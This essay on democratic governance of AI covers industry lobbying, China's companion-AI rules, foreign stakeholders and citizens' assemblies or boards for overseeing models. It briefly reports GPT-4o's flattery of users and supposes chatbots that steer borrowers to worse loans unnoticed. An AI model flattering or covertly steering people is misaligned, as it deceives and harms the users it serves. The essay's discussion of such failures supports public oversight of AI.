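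Suppose a proposed rule would cost five AI firms $100 million each and save 200 million people $5 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each firm would pay up to $100 million to stop it, while hardly anyone would write to a senator over $5. Legislators would hear from five well-prepared companies and almost nobody else. Regulatory capture can happen this way without bribery, because officials who hear mostly from one side may come to see the problem as that side does.

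AI companies have organised to lobby the federal government. According to their lobbying disclosures, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to just over $3 million. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Much larger sums went into the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a group whose main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules that would override state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and Meta was reported to be putting $65 million into state races. These sums totalled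 about $210 million nine months before the vote. That is a lot of money in politics, but Anthropic spent roughly the same amount on computing every two days in the third quarter.

Candidates backed by this money did not always win the early contests. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group funded through Anthropic's donation backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly kept her party's nomination. Other interest groups also spent heavily in these races, so the results are poor evidence of what AI money achieved by itself. Donations can also matter without changing an election result, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of facing a well-funded opponent.

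The industry's defeats in November's local votes on data centres fit Olson's theory better than they first appear to, because a data centre's burdens fall on one town, whose residents know each other and have a lot at stake. By contrast, borrowers whom a chatbot steers towards worse loans are scattered across the country and may not know it happened.

With Anthropic's donation, large AI firms were funding both sides of the argument, so it was not simply a dispute between industry and the public. Competition between donors may give voters a real choice, but only between positions that AI companies were willing to fund. Anthropic also has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

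Governments may also hold back from regulating AI without any lobbying. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that most states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. He adds that governments are short of expertise. About 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, compared with around 70% now, and government lawyers are "hopelessly outgunned" by company lawyers. A regulator that depends on firms to explain their own technology can end up sharing their view of it.

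Regulatory capture weakens both readings of the Pentagon dispute. If organised firms help to write the law, then a standard of "all lawful uses" partly reflects their choices as well as the voters'. But Anthropic is an organised firm too. It refused the executive in February while funding candidates for Congress, so it was trying to influence politics as well as asking the public to decide.

### China's rules on AI companions

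China's government has extensive power over AI firms but does not have to face voters. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The agencies had published a draft for comment in December, but nobody could vote them out over the final rules, which took effect on 15 July.

The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence in users or offering minors virtual relatives or partners. Before the deadline, several large providers restricted or shut down the companions that users had created, while others kept running with adjustments. Adults could lose a companion they had talked to for months, although the ban on virtual partners applied only to minors. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how users responded.

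The researchers analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies on RedNote, a Chinese social network with around 400 million monthly users. Some people moved their companions to another service or rebuilt them on their own computers, but often found that saved conversations did not bring back the shared memories or the familiar manner. They also remained under the same national rules, and many people lacked the equipment and skill to run a model at home.

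Users also tried to work out whom to blame. They compared the text of the rules with each company's explanation, and some argued that if one service could stay open, another had chosen to close. Others replied that the services that stayed open might have had better safeguards or different functions. Users shared instructions for saving companions and asked other people to respect attachments they did not feel themselves, but disagreed about whom to protest against and how.

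The study cannot show how many users objected, because Yuan and colleagues chose the posts for close reading rather than as a representative sample. They also caution that the rules may not have caused any particular closure. People posting on a Chinese platform may also have been careful about criticising the government.

The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that an unelected government can protect users better than a private firm does. China's rules cover notice before a service ends, the copying of users' data and channels for appeal. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice and no channel for appeal. The Chinese agencies gave users some power to contest how a provider treated them, but no comparable power over the rules.

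Elections might not have saved the companions either, because people who love an AI companion are a small minority and most voters might support strict rules to protect children. In a democracy, though, the minority could campaign openly for an exemption, challenge the rule before an independent court and help to vote out the government. These options make a bad rule easier to correct, though they do not guarantee a better one. The political theorist Ugur Aytac opposes direct state control of the algorithms that shape public debate on the related ground that a government could use them to protect itself from criticism.

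Regulators in democracies also override users. In February 2023 Replika, an American companion app, removed erotic role-play after Italy's data-protection authority took action against it. Users in other countries grieved over the change in their companions' behavior. Italians could at least hold their government responsible for its regulator, but American and Brazilian users had no vote in Italy.

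### People affected in other countries

The United States has about 340 million people. Even if all of them used OpenAI's products, at least 860 million of the company's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 72%, would live elsewhere. Even a perfectly democratic American law on chatbots would therefore leave most of the company's users without a say.

The Pentagon dispute had the same gap, because neither reading of it gives the people affected abroad any part in the decision. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, while its terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse intelligence about foreigners. The people living where the American military used Claude could not vote for the president who ordered the operation, and they were not customers who could complain to Anthropic.

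In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl stated the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. This would include people in other countries. If a factory pollutes a river that flows into the next country, it seems arbitrary to consult only the people upstream. AI systems cross borders even more easily, so the case for consulting people abroad looks at least as strong.

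But deciding whom to consult is hard. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) points out that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. Suppose a country is choosing whether to release the weights of a powerful model. If it keeps them secret, the effects may be mostly domestic. If it releases them, someone could use the model anywhere. Nobody can list the affected people until the vote is over, so Goodin concluded that the principle would have to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect. For a widely used AI model, that could mean nearly everybody on earth.

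Giving people influence in proportion to their stake would stop mildly affected people from outvoting people with more at stake through numbers alone. If 1,000 mildly affected people had one vote each, ten people with 200 times as much at stake would have 2,000 votes between them. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

A narrower principle would give a say only to people whom a rule binds. This principle is easier to apply because it leaves out some of the people who suffer most. It would include a Kenyan whose chatbot refuses her question, because the developer's rules limit what she can do with it, but not a Kenyan hospital that criminals attack with the same model, because no rule binds the hospital.

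There is no world government to hold a global vote on AI rules. If national governments represented their people instead, Chinese officials would represent the users whose AI companions disappeared under those officials' rules. A direct worldwide vote would avoid that, but some governments would not allow it, and a majority of humanity might impose rules about religion or sex that a particular country's citizens would reject.

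For now, each country can regulate what companies offer within its borders, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok. This works reasonably well for a chatbot's answers, which can vary by country. It does not protect a country from an attack launched from abroad, and it gives more influence to governments with large markets. Developers will change a product to keep their European customers, but may withdraw it from a small, poor country that asks for the same change.

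International agreements have so far left out most of the governments with the least leverage. A United Nations advisory body examined prominent international efforts to govern AI. Its principal researcher, Chesterman, reports that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. He adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it, so a rule that delayed a useful model might harm them even if it made Americans safer.

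Foreigners could have some oversight powers without having a vote. A developer could publish its test results in more languages, and a regulator could accept complaints from people abroad and investigate harm done there. An American court could hear a case brought by a foreign hospital that an American firm's system had harmed. These measures would let people abroad find out about a problem and press someone with authority over the developer to correct it, but would not let them approve a model before its release.

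## Giving citizens a direct say in how AI systems are set up

Executives and officials can both use control over AI systems for their own ends. Some political theorists would therefore give part of that control to ordinary citizens, who would decide how a system behaves directly rather than through markets or government ministries. Most of their proposals rely on sortition, the selection of a decision-making body's members by lottery, much as courts choose jurors.

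*Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes how such a body usually works. Organisers pick between 40 and 800 people at random, pay them for their time (often 40 hours or more) and help with things like childcare. The members hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question with trained facilitators, and make recommendations. Because members don't have to fund campaigns or win re-election, lobbyists can offer them less than they can offer legislators.

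### Aytac's citizen boards

In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes a Citizen Board of Governance inside each of the largest social media and search companies. Each board would have 51 citizens, chosen by a lottery that keeps important groups in proportion and paid enough for poorer people to serve. Members would serve for three years, and a third would leave each year so that newcomers could learn from experienced members and depend less on experts.

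A board could inspect how the company uses its algorithms, suspend one already in use, veto a new one or order a replacement. Suppose a video site's board decides that the recommendations keep too many teenagers awake. The members would specify a measurable result, such as shorter sessions after 11 p.m., choose a university or the company's own engineers to write the code, and check whether it achieved that result. The company would have to cooperate and pay part of the cost.

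Ten experts with research or industry experience would train the board's members and answer their questions. Each of the country's ten largest parties would appoint one, so the experts would be unlikely to share the same politics. An expert may still present a value judgement as a technical fact, for example by calling a ranking that hides women's videos "accurate". The board could then hold an adversarial hearing, in which opposing experts challenge each other's claims and the members judge whose reasoning is sound.

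The board would also have to hold such a hearing whenever it set its agenda for a new term. Campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send speakers, and the board would have to relate its agenda to the problems they raised. It would explain its decisions in public. Courts could overturn a decision that had no bearing on democratic debate, discriminated against a protected group or restricted free speech unacceptably, but not merely because it was bad policy.

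Aytac admits that a board of 51 is small, but keeps it that size because large groups find it hard to govern. Suppose 55% of the public would oppose an algorithm if they studied it. With a simple random draw, there is about a 24% chance that most of the board would support it. If the boards of five companies voted together, with 255 members in total, the chance would fall to about 5%. Selecting members in proportion to the groups in the population reduces the error somewhat, but luck would still affect close decisions.

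### Why Aytac rejects the alternatives

Breaking up the companies would leave the owners of each new firm in charge of its algorithm. It would also split up networks whose public value comes from connecting so many people. Letting users buy their own algorithms from an app store would spread power widely, but Aytac fears that people would see such different material that they could no longer debate the same events. If workers, users and communities elected a company's governors, candidates with money and connections would have an advantage.

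Under state control, politicians could decide how visible their critics were. Aytac compares this to "a defendant selecting the members of their own trial jury". He thinks a citizens' body that could only review algorithms afterwards would often act too late, so he places the body inside the company.

Aytac argues that people may want one thing as consumers and another as citizens. A smoker may support a smoking ban, and someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. may support a rule that makes the feed less absorbing. Aytac makes this distinction to answer an objection that a defender of markets could raise, that recommendations already follow what users click on.

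### Whether the argument extends to AI assistants

Aytac applies his argument only to social media and search, and parts of it do not apply to AI assistants. Breaking up a chatbot company would harm the public less than breaking up a social network, because people do not use chatbots to reach each other. Chatbot conversations are also mostly private, so there is less of a shared forum to protect.

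His objection to state control applies well to AI assistants, since a government that wrote an assistant's rules could make it describe ministers more favorably. His worry about a few firms shaping public debate also applies, at least when people ask assistants about elections, wars or vaccines.

Citizens' boards also raise practical difficulties. Aytac gives each board a single subject so that its members can master it, but an assistant's rules cover medicine, law, sex, politics and weapons. He also sets up boards country by country, so a developer could face conflicting orders from dozens of them. A citizens' board therefore seems promising for deciding how an assistant handles public affairs, but poorly suited to deciding how it writes code.

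*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme for AI models. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions like Anthropic's. Developers and research groups could submit candidates, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The government's AI testing centre would report how models trained on each one behaved. Developers could ignore the council, but to win federal contracts they would have to train their models on one of its choices.

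Choosing between finished documents is much easier than governing an algorithm. The council would also constrain the government as a buyer. If it had existed in February 2026 and its choices had covered the military, 100 citizens could have decided whether models sold to the Pentagon should help with mass surveillance. But the plan gives citizens little influence over a developer that doesn't need federal business, and the three constitutions might differ very little if developers wrote most of the candidates.

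### Proposals for a global process

Frazier's council would leave out everyone outside the United States. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a global process that would begin with the companies' chatbots, because no government can ask hundreds of millions of people a question in a week. The chatbots would ask users what AI should do and never do, and several models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, then in national citizens' assemblies, and finally in a global assembly.

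Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because chatbot users do not represent humanity and the models might distort what they said. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. No court could enforce the finished constitution, but governments and campaigners could cite it, as they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

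In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly to decide how fast AI should advance. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry should pace itself, but each firm and each government fears its rivals will race ahead. Landemore and Tang compare them to hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who will chase a hare instead if they stop trusting each other. Evaluators who work for the AI firms and apply the firms' own standards cannot reassure a rival. An assembly independent of firms and governments might be more credible, though it would still need someone to tell it what the firms were doing.

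### What firms and public bodies have tried

Most experiments so far have been much more modest. None of the firms in the table is known to have bound itself to follow the results.

| Exercise | Who took part | How organisers chose them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Sample meant to represent adults | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude |
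| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Varied sample of people who could read English | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Six companies' forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Representative sample | No product change that Meta reports |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 residents | Lottery | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 40 residents | Lottery | 35 recommendations to the county council |
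| California, 2026 | Any resident who wished | Volunteers | A report to "help guide" state policy |

In the 2023 exercise, participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. That model showed less bias about social groups than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate.

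Very little from the exercise reached Claude. In March 2024 Anthropic added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they hoped to use AI for. But according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

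OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that more directly changed the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts selected by OpenAI and gave their reasons, but did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

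The 80% figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it seems. The company had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model may have matched people's answers even where the written rule was vague. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that it never showed participants the final proposals or required them to weigh one principle against another, such as allowing erotica against protecting children. But it published the data, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the answers.

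According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to agents acting independently if users had to give final approval. Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash, Oracle and Cohere also took part in the forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says the forum put "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents", but the companies still made the decisions.

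Public bodies and universities have held assemblies as well. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* summarises a Swiss one, for which the national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. People could decline the invitation, so the 40 members may have been more interested in AI than the general public. A research centre organised the assembly and had no power to carry out its proposals. Stanford held a larger discussion of Colorado's AI law in October 2025, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the study compared participants with control groups, which helps to show whether the discussion itself changed their minds.

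The residents of Snohomish County advised their local government, which deploys AI systems. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. These included staff training and regular reports to the public, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

California invited everybody to share their priorities for AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the most popular demands, which included making AI companies accountable for the harm they cause. Volunteers tend to have stronger opinions than people who don't take part, so these results represent Californians in general less accurately than a random sample would.

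### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks such efforts are mostly a mistake. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he objects to involving more people in more decisions about AI, for five reasons:

1. Decisions about AI do not generally need this kind of public authorisation.
2. Legislatures, agencies and courts already govern AI.
3. Participation takes time and money, which people have in unequal amounts.
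4. Participants may overlook moral problems that a wider view would reveal.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would instead make existing public agencies more democratic.

His second reason is more persuasive in Europe than in the United States, where no agency can require a developer to change a lawful default. Choosing participants by lottery largely resolves the third, because only a few people have to take part and organisers can pay them. If each of the 255 members of Aytac's five boards earned $100,000 a year, the total would be $25.5 million, a small sum for companies of that size.

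The fourth reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that citizens may use a direct say to ask for less human control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants in its international surveys thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) respond to the first reason in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, arguing that listening to the people a system affects is part of treating them as equals, whether or not the system improves. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods between them. People with this power thought the algorithm was fairer, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

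Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may have realised that the original division was the best available. The experiment also suggests that a firm could misuse participation by holding a discussion that makes people feel better about rules it never meant to change. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore insist that decision-makers be willing to take people's needs into account. Himmelreich's argument is still strong against consulting everyone about everything, but weaker against a small, paid board with one subject and real authority.

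### Citizens who answer to no voters

The public cannot vote out citizens chosen by lottery. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving them the power to make policy would weaken democracy, because everyone else would have to accept their decisions with no way to hold them to account.

Aytac replies that his boards would take power from executives, whom voters cannot remove either, and would leave parliament's powers unchanged. This is a good answer to someone who prefers the present system, but it is less convincing to someone who would give the power to a regulator, since ministers can dismiss a regulator's head and parliament can question her.

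A public vote can supply some of the missing accountability. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The following year, 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change. Few people would want a referendum on every chatbot rule, but a legislature could instead keep the right to overrule a citizens' board openly, by passing a law.

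### Organised publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that a random sample of citizens can take the place of a public. On their account, democracy is a contest between organised groups that expect to meet again. The losers accept a decision because they may win next time, and members of a union, church or party learn to bargain with people who want different things. Forty strangers who meet for three weekends seldom form lasting ties, and nobody may push for their recommendations after they go home.

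Farrell and Han point to the dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in it. The groups argued for ten years, and most found the result acceptable, though few got everything they wanted.

This approach works when the people affected know who they are and care enough to organise. Kidney patients meet both conditions, but applicants may never learn that software ranked them. A ten-year process is also far too slow for a model that its developer may replace in months.

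Farrell and Han accept that assemblies can be useful alongside parties and movements, and Aytac's boards would partly combine assemblies with such groups. For example, a tenants' association could gather signatures to put rent-setting software on a board's agenda, and could continue to raise complaints after the board's members had changed.

### Who chooses the question

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that companies can leave out awkward subjects when they consult the public. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners described quick consultations on narrow questions, with little public involvement when a firm first decides what to build. OpenAI, for example, asked people to rank chatbot answers but did not ask them whether to release a model, what to charge for it or how long to keep it available.

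A firm can also invite people to decide but set conditions that are impossible to meet. Facebook promised to follow user votes on policy changes if at least 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's proposals. Facebook had a billion users, so the vote would have been binding only if 300 million had taken part. The company adopted its proposals, including one that ended these votes.

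In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, one small citizens' body chooses the questions and a larger one answers them, as Ovadya explains. If an AI developer used this model, citizens could choose questions about advertising or prices even if the company preferred to discuss its chatbot's tone.

### Contesting a system after its release

No assembly can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do, so people also need ways to challenge it once it is in use. Cohen and Suzor note that most existing procedures deal with individual complaints. A user can appeal the removal of a post, for example, but one appeal does not show whether the system treats thousands of other people the same way. Lawsuits can combine many complaints, but only if what the system does is illegal.

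*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from anyone affected by a particular AI system and looking for patterns in them. The organisation running the scheme would decide beforehand which patterns should lead it to act. The American reporting system for vaccines works like this. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusual number of them after a particular vaccine gives officials a reason to investigate. Later analysis of such reports helped establish that the risk of heart inflammation from COVID-19 vaccines was concentrated in younger men.

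Suppose 1 in 10,000 users who ask an AI assistant for loan advice normally complains about it. If 500,000 people ask after an update, a regulator should expect about 50 complaints. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 70, so 150 would strongly suggest that something had changed, even if no single complaint proved it.

Other schemes collect reports but make less use of them. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain news stories about many different systems. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually lead a firm to fix one fault at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that began with a pattern in the complaints.

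Social media can give citizens a say by accident. In April 2025, so many people posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery that OpenAI withdrew the update responsible within about a week. But the examples spread partly because they were often funny or alarming, and a dull fault that affects only a few people may never attract attention.

The effect of the reports also depends on who receives them. A developer can correct a fault at once, but it can also ignore the evidence. A government agency or charity cannot change the model, but it can publish what it finds or go to court. In 2021 Mozilla used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's algorithm often recommended videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. A similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay helped the drivers organise and led to legislation.

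People can report only what they notice. A borrower knows that a bank's algorithm has rejected her, so a charity could compare complaints from different groups and look for discrimination. If an AI system steered people without their noticing, few would report it, so finding it would still take deliberate testing.

### When participation becomes oversight

To oversee a system, citizens first need information that the firm has not selected for them. OpenAI's participants saw only the prompts the company gave them. Members of a citizens' board would need the results of internal tests, including unfavorable ones, and a budget for tests of their own. They would also need access to critics, which Aytac's adversarial hearings provide for but a training course written by the developer would not.

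Someone must also be obliged to act on what the citizens decide. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. Giving citizens power through a company's own rules may not be enough either. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but staff and investors forced his return within days. Cohen and Suzor note that the board had failed to give clear reasons. A citizens' board that published its reasons and was backed by statute would be harder to defy, although a company could still withdraw its product from the country.

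A citizens' assembly would be too slow to handle an emergency, but *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that it could set binding limits on officials' powers in advance and judge afterwards whether they had kept to them. For instance, it could decide when a regulator may switch off a model that hospitals rely on.

Finally, citizens need a way to reopen a decision. Otherwise a developer could defend a 2028 model by citing a vote from 2026, before anyone had seen how the new model behaved. A board could be required to review a rule whenever fault reports passed a set number, a campaign gathered enough signatures or the developer replaced the model. A permanent body could do this more easily than one that disbands after three weekends. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent body for the United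 Kingdom.

Of the exercises held so far, Snohomish County's probably comes closest to oversight, because residents can vote out councillors who ignore the 35 recommendations. But the council can decide only how the county uses AI, and the developer of any chatbot it buys will still choose its defaults.
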